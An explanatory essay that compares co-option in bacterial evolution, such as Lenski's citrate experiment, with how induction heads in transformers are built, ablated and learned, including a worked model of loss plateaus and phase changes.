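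The Talk.Origins Archive presents the pathway as an irreducibly complex system that evolved within about 70 years. Flood and Copley (2018), in *Genome-Wide Analysis of Transcriptional Changes and Genes That Contribute to Fitness*, tested part of that claim. They deleted either the gene for PcpB or the gene that switches the pathway on, then gave the bacteria only pentachlorophenol as food. Normal bacteria multiplied tenfold, while neither mutant grew. The experiment shows that the pathway needs PcpB and its switch, but not that it needs each of the other four enzymes. With other food available, both mutants grew in the presence of pentachlorophenol, but they produced 10 and 23 per cent less cell mass than normal bacteria.

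The second step looks like an obstacle to gradual evolution, because a cell with PcpB but not PcpD would turn one poison into a worse one, which kills *E. coli* at concentrations below a millionth of a mole per litre. Flood and Copley found that the bacterium that has this pathway responds to pentachlorophenol much as it does to other chemicals that damage its membrane, and shows little sign of stress from the later compounds. They suggest that its defences against those compounds may already be active. If these defences are older than the pathway, they could have protected cells while the pathway was incomplete, although nobody has tested a cell at that stage.

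The evidence here combines similarity with a date, so it is stronger than the evidence for the flagellum. It is weaker than observation because nobody recorded the order in which the enzymes came together. The date is also uncertain, because PcpB and PcpA may come from a pathway that digested a natural chlorinated phenol, in which case part of the assembly could be older than the industrial chemical.

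Researchers have watched the beginning of a similar process in *E. coli*. *Mutations Elevate an Underground Pathway to a Physiologically Relevant Protopathway* (2025) describes a strain that needed a new way to make PLP, the active form of vitamin B6. Many enzymes have weak side activities, and a chain of these probably already produced tiny amounts of the missing ingredient. Two mutations were enough to make the chain useful. One changed an enzyme that normally processes sugar and seems to have increased PLP production. The other disabled a gene and seems to have slowed PLP breakdown.

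The new route wastes energy by removing a phosphate group in its first step and restoring it in the last, and the mutations disrupt the rest of the cell's metabolism enough to impair growth. But it shows how co-option can start before any part performs its new function well. Selection had something to improve because the side activities already produced a little of what the cell needed.

### Citrate in the flask

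The best-documented case comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*. The bacteria live on glucose, in a liquid that also contains citrate, which helps them take up iron. *E. coli* cannot normally grow on citrate when oxygen is present (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023, *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*). After about 31,000 generations, one population gained that ability. After 30 years, it was still the only one of the twelve that had (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

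The change may have taken so long because it needed one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or because it needed a more ordinary mutation that worked only in cells with certain earlier ones. Lenski's laboratory regularly freezes samples of every population and can revive them. In *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation* (2008), Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski compared the two explanations by restarting evolution from cells frozen at different points in the population's history. If a single rare mutation was enough, early and late cells should have been equally likely to produce citrate users.

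Citrate users arose only in replays started from cells frozen at generation 20,000 or later. They appeared 4, 5 and 8 times in three sets of replays with 72, 340 and 2,800 cultures. The team also searched 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor and 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations, and found no citrate users. By generation 20,000, then, the population had acquired at least one mutation that made the later change more likely, which the researchers call potentiation. Even with potentiation, citrate users remained rare.

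Blount, Jeffrey Barrick and colleagues identified the next step in *Genomic Analysis of a Key Innovation* (2012). *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally off when oxygen is present. The cell reads a gene only when its promoter, a nearby stretch of DNA that acts as a switch, is active. A copying error duplicated a segment of DNA that included *citT*. One copy ended up beside a neighbouring gene's promoter, which is active when oxygen is present, so the cell began to make the protein.

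The first citrate users grew poorly on their new food. Further mutations refined the ability, partly by adding more copies of the new combination of promoter and gene. The transporter exports other useful compounds in exchange for citrate, and a later mutation increased production of a second transporter that brings some of them back. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, let citrate users evolve for another 2,500 generations, some with citrate as their only food, and found that many cells still died, so the refinement remains incomplete.

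Researchers have the ancestors, the intermediate samples and the DNA of each, so they have observed this co-option directly. But the change was modest. The transporter could already carry citrate, and the co-opted part was the promoter, which began to control a different gene. No new protein appeared, and nobody has shown that the bacteria evolved a new mechanism with many necessary parts. The experiment is stronger evidence that an earlier mutation can make a later innovation possible than that co-option can build a flagellum.

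How much the earlier mutations matter depends on the conditions. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich selected directly for growth on citrate and reported 46 separate citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. In Lenski's flasks, any new citrate user also has to compete for glucose. In the title of their paper, Leon and colleagues attribute the innovation to "maintaining adaptive potential until competition subsides". Potentiation therefore helps explain the result of Lenski's experiment, but *E. coli* does not always need thousands of generations to evolve citrate use.

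The same experiment also produced a mild form of the dependence that Muller described, in which something optional becomes needed. Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012), in *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, found that three other populations had come to need citrate for their best growth on glucose. They were not eating the citrate but relying on its help with iron, which had been available from the start. The dependence is mild because citrate is part of the environment rather than the cell, and the bacteria need it only to grow at their best.

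### Why scaffolds are hard to document

None of these cases is a clear example of a molecular scaffold, and well-documented scaffolds are very rare compared with cases of co-option. To establish one, biologists have to show that a supporting part existed, that the later mechanism depended on it while forming, and that the part then disappeared. Relatives that still have the part can provide evidence that it existed and was lost. But organisms often lose genes, so a lost gene may not have supported anything. Showing that the mechanism could not have formed without the part would require an experiment on the intermediate stage, which usually no longer exists.

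The history of the syringe includes a partial example. The syringes of rhizobia, bacteria that live in partnership with plants, once had the same kind of secretin as most others. According to Abby and Rocha, the bacteria later acquired another secretin from a different machine and lost most of the original. The surviving fragment is the end that attaches to the syringe's inner ring. The new secretin lacks this end, and Abby and Rocha suggest that the fragment now links it to the ring. On that reading, the old secretin kept the syringe working while its replacement arrived, and then most of it became unnecessary. If the bacteria had lost the whole gene, nothing would show that their unusual secretin had replaced another.

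## What is an induction head made of, and does it fail when a part is removed?

Biologists have to infer what the ancestors of the flagellum and the syringe could do, but researchers can read every number inside a trained transformer. This lets them follow an induction head through a single prediction and then switch off its parts.

An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, and researchers call the two together an induction circuit.

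### One prediction, step by step

Suppose a transformer with two attention layers reads "lamp kettle moon river kettle", where each word is one token. "Moon" rarely follows "kettle" in ordinary English, so the model can predict "moon" next only from the earlier text.

An attention head computes three lists of numbers at each position: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the head should look for from that position, the key is what queries from other positions can match, and the value is the information that the head can move. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i and each W is a table of learned weights, then

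qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ.

The head compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a high score when the lists are similar. It then converts the scores into attention weights that sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ).

Finally, the head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by W_O, and adds the result, W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, to the residual stream at position i. So the queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the values and W_O determine what information moves.

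In layer 1, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the residual stream. Each position then holds two pieces of information:

| Position | Token | Preceding token, written by layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none |
| 2 | kettle | lamp |
| 3 | moon | kettle |
| 4 | river | moon |
| 5 | kettle | river |

In layer 2, the induction head forms its query at position 5 from the token "kettle". It forms its keys from the last column of the table, so the query matches the key at position 3. The value there comes from the token "moon". The head copies this value to position 5, and the model's final step turns it into a higher probability for "moon". If the keys came from the tokens themselves, the query would match "kettle" and the head would copy the wrong word.

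The match has to be strong because every other position also receives some attention. If the matching key scores 5 and all the others score 0, position 3 gets 97 per cent of the attention in this five-word text. In a text of 1,000 words, it would get only 13 per cent. The matching key would have to score about 12 for position 3 to get more than 99 per cent.

Elhage and colleagues call it composition when a later head uses what an earlier head wrote. The later head can use this output to compute its queries, keys or values. The induction head above uses it for its keys, so the previous-token head affects where the induction head attends. When a later head uses the output for its values, the earlier head affects what information moves, and the two behave more like one combined head.

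### Five computations and three subcircuits

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied induction circuits in a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each. Each sequence contained pictures of two different handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to look them up in the sequence. After training, it was right 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random choice between the two labels.

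The researchers divided the circuit's work into five computations:

1. **Attend to the previous token.** A layer-1 head attends from each label to the picture before it.
2. **Copy the previous token.** The same head writes the content of that picture into the residual stream at the label.
3. **Route the inputs.** A layer-2 head reads its query from the current picture, its keys from what layer 1 wrote, and its values from the labels.
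4. **Match.** The layer-2 head gives most attention to the position whose key matches the query.
5. **Copy the label.** The layer-2 head passes the label at that position to the output.

The researchers grouped these computations into three subcircuits. Layer 1 attends to the previous token and copies it. Match routes the queries and keys and then matches them. Copy routes the values and passes the label to the output. The researchers arrived at this grouping by clamping, which means they held some computations at perfect values throughout training and observed how the rest learned.

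Routing ties the two layers to each other. Different networks write the same information into different parts of the residual stream, depending on their initial random weights. Singh and colleagues took the first layer from a trained network and trained a new second layer on top of it. The new layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random initialization. A previous-token head that works well in one network may therefore be of little immediate use in another.

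Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a similar three-part structure by another method in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They used a highly simplified network with one head per layer and proved that, under idealised conditions, 19 numbers describe all its weights throughout training. Only three of these became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the query to that item, and the third outputs the label.

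When the other 16 numbers are zero, the network's equations show what each remaining number contributes. If the output number is zero, the network produces nothing. If the matching number is zero, the head attends equally to every position and returns an average of the whole sequence. If the number for attending to the previous item is zero, each label carries an average of everything so far, so the query has much less to match. Each layer has only one head, so no other head can take over a missing function.

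### Why one layer is not enough

A model with a single attention layer can use earlier text only crudely. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, raising the probability of tokens that had already appeared. Such a head can make "moon" more likely because that word occurred earlier, but it can't use the fact that "moon" came after "kettle".

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer can do the full task only if it is very large. Let n be the length of the sequence, h the number of heads, m the length of the lists that each head works with, and p the number of bits used to store each number. A one-layer transformer can always give the right answer only if

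h · m · p ≥ c · n

for some positive constant c. With two layers, fixed values of h and m are enough, and p needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of n. Doubling the length of the text therefore doubles the minimum size for one layer but adds only a fixed amount to the size that is enough for two.

The proof treats the transformer as a way of sending a message. Alice has k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but she doesn't know which. If she can send him only one message, it must contain at least k bits, because he might want any of them. The proof combines their information in one sequence. Bob places a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the middle one, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. A working induction circuit would match the two question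 marks and return the 0 that follows the first.

In a single layer, each token's contribution to the attention sums depends only on that token, its position and the final query. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her bits without knowing where Bob put his question mark. She sends him the totals, which take roughly h · m · p bits, and he adds his own contributions and reads off the answer. Bob could recover any of her k bits this way, so h · m · p can't be much smaller than k, which is about half of n. The argument fails for two layers because layer 1 can combine each of Alice's bits with Bob's symbol before it.

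Sanford and colleagues' theorem covers all one-layer designs, not just the one that training produced. It therefore offers the kind of evidence that Behe's amended definition requires, which a knockout can't provide.

Sanford and colleagues proved only that a one-layer solution must be large. The smallest GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 heads per layer, each working with lists of 64 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the product of these three quantities, h · m · p, is about 12,000, while the model reads at most 1,024 tokens, so the theorem does not rule out a one-layer solution of that width. Training may still not find one. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which Alberto Bietti's group had difficulty training one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are also enough for induction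 heads that match a run of several earlier tokens.

### What happened when researchers removed heads

The trained network in Singh and colleagues' experiment had far more heads than an induction circuit needs. All eight heads in layer 2 behaved to some extent like induction heads, and three heads in layer 1 were previous-token heads. The researchers switched off different combinations:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
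|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Any one layer-2 head except the strongest | Almost unchanged |
| The strongest layer-2 head | About 98–99% |
| Every layer-2 head except the strongest | About 98% |
| All three previous-token heads | 69.87% |
| The other five layer-1 heads | 99.32% |
| All eight layer-1 heads | 11% |

In the three tests that removed groups of layer-1 heads, the researchers kept the layer-2 values unchanged, so the damage affected only matching. Removing the previous-token heads hurt matching badly, while removing the other five hardly affected it. The 70 per cent that remained without the previous-token heads suggests that the other five also carry some of the information. With all eight removed, the network did worse than random guessing among the five possible labels.

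The other five heads mattered for copying. When the researchers kept the attention weights in layer 2 unchanged and let the removal affect only the values, removing these five heads reduced accuracy to 34 per cent. Removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left it at 99.85 per cent. The layer-1 heads contributed to accuracy almost entirely through layer 2, since blocking their direct route to the output lowered it by only 0.01 percentage points.

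The connections between the layers were also redundant. One previous-token head supplied three of the strongest induction heads, another supplied two of them, and a third supplied one. The strongest induction head received input from all three. Together, a single previous-token head and the strongest induction head reached 90 per cent accuracy when the researchers preserved the values. The two-layer language model that Elhage and colleagues examined had less redundancy, because one layer-1 head appeared to supply all the induction heads.

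Whether the circuit needs all its parts has to be checked separately for functions and for heads. The network can't do the task if it lacks a mechanism for either matching or copying, but removing a single head usually has little effect because other heads perform the same function. The network didn't need the extra induction heads to learn the task either. Each of the eight induction heads learned it when it was the only active head in its layer throughout training, although more slowly.

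Gene duplication creates similar redundancy, as with the two interchangeable proteases in Ho-Stuart's clotting scheme. In yeast, Zhenglong Gu and colleagues (2003) found that deleting a gene was less likely to do serious harm if the gene had a duplicate. But duplicate genes start as copies, whereas attention heads start with different random weights and learn similar functions separately. Duplicates can also divide the work until both become necessary, as they did in the fungal ring. Singh and colleagues saw a hint of this division in attention heads. The strongest head made more mistakes when copying two of the five labels, and two other heads made almost none on those labels. Their other tests of whether later heads specialise in correcting earlier ones gave mixed results.

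### What a knockout can miss

Whether the induction circuit fits Behe's original definition depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are the three subcircuits, the circuit fits, because it needs all three to work. If the parts are individual heads, the circuit in Singh and colleagues' network does not fit, although one in a network with a single head in each layer might.

Removing any one of the seven weaker layer-2 heads has almost no effect, but together those seven can replace the eighth, which is the strongest. Singh and colleagues therefore warn against relying only on single-head knockouts. They also switched off every head but one, which shows what that head can do by itself. Removing all the heads that share a function tests whether the network needs that function.

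A network can also compensate for a missing part without further training. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer partly made up for the loss. A small drop in performance after a component is removed may therefore mean that the component was unimportant or that another one compensated for it.

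### Removing induction heads from larger models

The weights of large models are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour. Olsson and colleagues tested models on repeated random sequences. They counted a head as an induction head only if it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and also raised the probability of predicting that following token. Many later studies measure only the attention, so a head with a high "induction score" may not raise the probability of the token it attends to.

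Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested models with seven to nine billion weights. In one task, they showed a model lists of 14 letters, each list followed by an exact copy, and then a new list to reproduce. After recalling a letter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, gave the correct next one with a probability of 0.98. Removing one induction head made little difference. Removing 50 induction heads reduced the probability to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads reduced it only to 0.90.

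The decline was sometimes abrupt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, still scored 0.91 after losing 25 induction heads, but scored zero after losing 50. Losing 50 random heads did no harm, although losing 100 random heads also reduced the score to zero. Removing enough heads of any kind can break a model, so a test that removes many heads needs a comparison with random removal.

How many heads a model can lose also depends on the task. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing one induction head from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had little effect on its ability to recognise patterns in a prompt, but removing more than three effectively disabled that ability.

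Sometimes a single component does matter. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studied sequences in which the correct next token depended on a hidden context. Removing one head that identified the context substantially reduced a later induction head's attention to the correct tokens. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small models. In Pythia-70M, this lowered a measure of copying by 1.41, while removing the part of the same layer that processes each position separately lowered it by 2.16. Real language models may therefore rely on components absent from the attention-only networks in which researchers first worked out the circuit.

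Removing a group of heads can also mislead, because some heads have more than one role. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) examined 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. Removing the strongest induction heads reduced accuracy on such tasks more than removing random heads did, but some of those induction heads also acted like function-vector heads. When the researchers kept the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads.

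The same experiments had a different result on ordinary text, where Yin and Steinhardt measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million weights, this improvement depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the difference shrank in larger models. Behe's definition refers to a system's "basic function", but in-context learning covers several abilities, and a model can lose one while keeping another.

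Some model designs also depend more on induction heads than others. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a standard model with grown models, which gain layers during training, and looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly. Removing larger shares of the induction heads reduced the grown and looped models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt more than it reduced the standard model's. In all three kinds, removing function-vector heads reduced that ability even more.

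## Why does the loss stay flat and then fall?

A network gains little from two of an induction circuit's three subcircuits if it lacks the third, so we need to explain how gradient descent begins to form any of them.

Small transformers learn the circuit anyway. Their loss typically drops a little at the start of training, hardly changes for a long time and then falls steeply. Researchers call the flat stretch a loss plateau and the steep fall a phase change.

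The loss falls very slowly during the plateau. Training starts from random weights, so every part of the future circuit already works very slightly, and improving any one part lowers the loss by a tiny amount. A model small enough to solve by hand shows how these improvements lead to a long plateau and then a sudden fall.

### A product of parts

Suppose that a network has k parts, and that the numbers w₁, w₂, …, w_k measure how well each part works, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. The network's output is the product of these numbers and the correct output is 1, so the loss is

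L = ½(1 − w₁w₂…w_k)².

If any part is at 0, the loss is ½ however good the others are. Gradient descent changes the first part at the rate

dw₁/dt = (1 − w₁w₂…w_k) · w₂w₃…w_k,

and the same formula holds for every other part. Here t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.01, 100 units of time are 10,000 steps. The bracket is the remaining error, which is close to 1 at the start. It multiplies the product of all the other parts, so the signal to improve a part depends on how well the others already work.

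Let every part start at the same small value ε. The parts then stay equal, and while they are small each of them grows at the rate

dw/dt ≈ w^(k−1).

A single part grows at a rate close to 1 from the beginning. It approaches its final value along a smooth exponential curve, without a plateau. With two parts, each grows in proportion to its own size and needs a time of about ln(1/ε) to get from ε to near 1. With three or more parts, the early growth is far slower, because the square or cube of a small number is much smaller than the number itself. The wait is then about

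1 / ((k − 2) · ε^(k−2)).

| Number of parts | Wait if ε = 0.01 | Wait if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

Starting ten times lower hardly matters with two parts, but it multiplies the wait by 10 with three parts and by 100 with four.

For three parts that start at 0.01, the full equation gives the following course:

| Time | Each part | Product | Loss |
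|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 | 0.500 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 98 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.004 |

The parts take half of the total time to grow from 0.01 to 0.02, and this growth lowers the loss by only seven millionths. By time 90 every part works ten times as well as it did at the start, but the loss has barely changed. Most of the fall then happens within two units of time. The rule for changing the weights is the same throughout, and no outside event sets off the fall.

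The wait is shorter if one part already works. If one of the three parts starts at 1 and the others at 0.01, each of the two weak parts grows in proportion to the other, as in the two-part case, and the wait drops from 100 to about 5. If the stronger part starts at 0.5 instead, the wait is about 9. If two parts start at 1, there is no plateau. The calculation is the same regardless of why a part already works.

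If every part starts at exactly zero, none of them changes, because the gradient for each part is proportional to the product of the others. With three parts, two zeros are enough to stop all three from changing. If only one part is zero, it still receives a gradient from the other two and can move away from zero.

The point where all the parts are zero is a saddle point: the gradient there is zero, although some directions still lead downhill. With k parts, moving all of them from 0 to ε lowers the loss by about ε^k. For ε = 0.01, that is about 1/10,000 with two parts and 1/1,000,000 with three. Networks start with random weights, so they avoid the exact saddle point, but they still start close to it if those weights are small.

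The figures above assume that the parts start positive. If their product starts negative, the parts first shrink until the smallest changes sign, and then they grow. The waits also apply only to gradient descent, since evolutionary waiting times depend on mutation rates and population sizes.

### From single numbers to attention heads

In a real network, a part is a table of weights rather than a single number. Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris (2022) called this kind of learning multi-component learning and studied it using vectors, which are lists of numbers. In their simplest case, gradient descent adjusts two vectors so that multiplying each entry of one by each entry of the other reproduces a target table.

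A long random vector is almost at right angles to any given target. Nearly all of it is therefore irrelevant, and only a small component points the right way. Training proceeds as follows:

1. **Decay.** The irrelevant components shrink, which gives an early fall in the loss.
2. **Plateau.** The correct component of each vector grows slowly, in proportion to how well the other vector already matches its own target.
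3. **Fall.** Once the correct components dominate, each strengthens the signal to the other, and the loss drops quickly.

Jermyn and Shlegeris expected the plateau to lengthen with the number of components, as it does in the product model. The plateau's length also depends on the rank of the target table, which is the number of vector pairs that must be added together to produce it. With more pairs, some random vector is more likely to start near one of the targets. The pairs also reach their targets at different times, which spreads out the fall.

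They concluded that higher rank shortens the plateau. With vectors of 100 numbers, the plateau disappeared when the target had the full rank of 100. The trend was not perfectly steady, since the plateau was more drawn out at rank 10 than at rank 1. With Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, a plateau returned even at full rank.

Jermyn and Shlegeris also trained a simplified attention head made of four tables of weights, all of which had to be right at the same time. Its loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. Many settings of the tables solve this task equally well, since reversing the signs of two tables leaves their product unchanged, so a solution usually lies fairly close to the starting point. The simplified head left out the step that converts scores into attention weights, and that step matters for how an induction head begins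 to form.

### Holding parts at their final values

Singh and colleagues extended the model to three vectors and used it to interpret experiments on a transformer. When all three vectors were trained together, the loss had a long plateau. Clamping one vector at its correct value shortened the plateau, and when two were clamped, the loss followed a smooth exponential curve.

This provided a test for a real network, which is to clamp some of its computations and let the rest learn. If the loss still plateaus before it falls, the rest probably contains at least two parts that depend on each other. If the loss falls along a smooth exponential curve, the rest probably contains only one part.

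In the task with handwritten characters, the transformer learned early to give equal weight to the two labels in the sequence and to ignore the other three. This made it right half the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice among all five. The loss stayed near ln 2, about 0.69, until the phase change.

For the clamping experiments, the researchers concentrated on a circuit with a single induction head, the one that had become strongest in the full network. They then clamped different computations:

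| Clamped | Still learning | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | A phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of layer 1 | Match and copy | A sharper phase change lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copy | Layer 1 and match | A small plateau, then a phase change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
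| Layer 1 and match | Copy | A smooth exponential fall |
| Layer 1 and copy | Match | A nearly exponential fall |

Giving the head perfect attention to the previous token made little difference by itself, because the head still had to learn to pass on that token's information. Clamping all of layer 1 helped much more, but a phase change remained because matching and copying still had to develop together. The network learned either one quickly when the rest of the circuit already worked. Singh and colleagues identified their three subcircuits from these results.

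Researchers had already suspected that layer 1 and matching depend on each other. The role of copying was a surprise because many had assumed copying was easy to learn. It is easy if the induction head already attends to the right label, but if the head attends equally to both labels, better copying can't help the network identify the correct one.

The evidence for layer 1 is less direct than for the other two. No clamp left only layer 1 learning, so the experiments did not show whether its loss would fall smoothly. The clamp on layer 1 also simplified the task by keeping the information for matching separate from the information for copying instead of adding them together. This may account for some of the gain in speed, but it does not explain the phase change that remained, which suggests that matching and copying do depend on each other.

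Clamping can also slow learning. When the researchers forced every layer-1 head to attend to the previous token, the model learned much more slowly. They suspect this is because some of these heads normally help with copying.

### Parts that work imperfectly

In the product model, a part still shortens the wait when it works only half as well as it should. Singh and colleagues found something similar when they clamped an induction head's attention at different strengths, including one run with 70 per cent on the correct label and 30 per cent on the wrong one.

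With perfect attention, the loss fell exponentially. As the researchers weakened the preference for the correct label, the loss fell more slowly. When the preference reached zero, the usual plateau and phase change returned, and the network ignored the clamped head and learned the task with its other heads. So the plateau disappears gradually as the clamped head improves, and the head doesn't have to cross a threshold before it helps.

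The loss also fell smoothly and exponentially when a head was clamped to attend only to the wrong label. The network copied both labels from the sequence and then subtracted the one that the clamped head supplied. The head was useful because it reliably distinguished the two labels, even though an induction head needs to attend to the correct one.

### Is each part learning suddenly?

Saphra advises repeating an analysis on saved copies of a network, but this can hide smooth learning in one part of a circuit. Researchers often follow a circuit's formation by measuring one of its parts in each copy. Singh and colleagues measured two parts of their circuit this way, replacing certain computations with perfect ones in each saved copy and recording the loss. Both measurements showed a phase change. But when they clamped the same computations throughout training, they found that the network learns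 copying, at least, smoothly when the rest of the circuit works.

The product model shows why measuring saved copies and clamping give different results. During ordinary training, every w stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply, because its training signal depends on the others. Saved copies would therefore show a sudden change in w₁, even though w₁ would rise smoothly if the other parts were already at 1. They show when w₁ improved, but we need clamping to tell whether that timing depended on the other parts.

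A sharp fall in the loss need not mean that any component changed abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, cites Singh and colleagues' work to make this point, and describes many heads that gradually develop induction-like behaviour and together produce a sharp transition. The combined effect of many heads can't be the whole explanation, though, because Singh and colleagues also saw a phase change when only one layer-2 head was active during training. The plateau in those runs must come from functions that depend on one another within the circuit.

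### Different data delay different parts

If the subcircuits are real parts, making one of them harder to learn should delay the whole circuit. Singh and colleagues tested this by changing the data. Increasing either the number of character classes or the number of possible labels delayed the phase change.

More character classes and more labels slowed learning for different reasons. When the researchers clamped everything except matching, adding classes slowed learning but adding labels did not. When they clamped everything except copying, the reverse was true. This makes sense because a network with more classes to tell apart needs more precise matching, and one with more labels needs more precise copying. Clamping only layer 1 could not separate the two causes, since adding either classes or labels then caused a delay.

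Singh and colleagues tentatively suggest that a large vocabulary of tokens may make copying harder for language models to learn and so delay induction heads. Developers often prefer a large vocabulary because the same text takes fewer tokens. The experiment used at most a few dozen labels, whereas language models have many thousands of tokens, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

The researchers found the same division into subcircuits when they repeated the work from five different random initialisations. They also saw the same effects of the data in most of them, although a network with 15 labels sometimes learned as quickly as one with 10. Repeating the work is practical because the networks are tiny, and a standard training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

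### Which part comes first?

Clamping shows that the parts delay one another, but not how the first one starts to form. Muşat and colleagues explained how this happens in their simplified network. The network reads a list of N items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again, and has to output that item's label.

The network has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the list of numbers that represents an item. For D = 16, that is 7,168 weights. The proof that 19 numbers can describe them all relies on symmetry. All the weights start at zero, and the data look the same, on average, after any rotation of the items and labels, so the average gradient must look the same too. This rules out any pattern of weights that favours one direction over another, and the few patterns that remain need only 19 numbers.

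Muşat and colleagues then trained the network with 16 of these numbers fixed at zero, leaving only the three that make up the induction head. Those three developed almost exactly as before, but slightly faster. So in this network, the induction head did not need the other 16 to develop.

The three numbers also start at exactly zero. In the product model nothing would ever move from there, but here training gets going because a score of zero does not mean zero attention. A head whose scores are all zero attends equally to everything it can see and returns the average. That average contains a little of the right answer, so the parts can develop in this order:

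1. **Output.** The average includes all N items and all N labels, so the correct label makes up a share of 1/(2N). Passing this average on is slightly better than outputting nothing. It lowers the loss from 1 to 1 − 1/(2N), which is 0.995 for a list of 100 pairs. The signal is of order 1/N, and the output number takes a time of order N to develop.
2. **Match.** Once the output works, the loss would fall if layer 2 attended more to the correct label. Layer 1 is still untrained, but it already leaves a clue. At each position it stores an average of everything earlier, and an item has a larger share in this average at its own label than at any later position. Layer 2 can begin to match the current item to this faint trace. The signal is of order 1/N², so matching takes a time of order N².
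3. **Previous item.** A stronger trace now makes matching more accurate, so layer 1 begins to attend specifically to the item just before each label. This also takes a time of order N².

The parts develop in order from the output back to the first layer. Each part can lower the loss as it develops because the later computations can already use a little of what it supplies. The output alone, however, lowers the loss very little when the list is long.

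The 50 per cent plateau in Singh and colleagues' experiment is a similar intermediate state. Their network gave equal weight to the two labels in the sequence, which requires some copying but can be done without identifying the correct label. They also tested saved copies of the network and found that copying improved sooner than the rest of the circuit, which agrees with the order that Muşat and colleagues proved.

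### How long the network waits

Muşat and colleagues count each number as having emerged once it passes one half. Let γ stand for the output number, β for matching and α for attention to the previous item. For a long list, their equations simplify at the start of training to

dγ/dt ≈ (1 − γ)/N

dβ/dt ≈ γ · e^α / (2N²)

dα/dt ≈ β · dβ/dt.

In these equations, as in the product model, β gets no signal until γ has grown, and α gets none until β has. The difference is the factor e^α, which is 1 when α is zero, so matching can begin before layer 1 has learned anything.

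For a list of 100 pairs, the equations give roughly these times:

| Event | Time, in general | Time for N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Output passes one half | 0.7N | 70 |
| Matching passes one half | N² | 10,000 |
| Attention to the previous item passes one half | 1.7N² | 17,000 |
| The loss falls steeply | 2.5N² | 25,000 |

The researchers define the induction head as having emerged when all three numbers have passed one half, which happens before it works well. It still spreads its attention almost evenly over a long list, so the correct label receives only slightly more than an equal share and the loss is still flat. The loss falls steeply later, after matching and attention to the previous item have strengthened each other further.

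All the later times grow with the square of the list's length, so doubling the number of pairs makes them about four times as long. Muşat and colleagues suggest that this may help explain an earlier finding that networks learn to use their context more readily when items appear in bursts. If related items occur close together, the network has less irrelevant material to search, as if the list were shorter. They leave testing this idea to later work.

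### What the calculation assumes

Muşat and colleagues' results depend on several simplifications. Training starts with every weight at exactly zero, and each step averages the gradient over all possible data instead of a random sample. The network has no layers that process positions separately, and it stores each attention layer's output beside the existing information instead of summing the two. The loss is the squared error, whereas language models normally use the logarithm of a probability.

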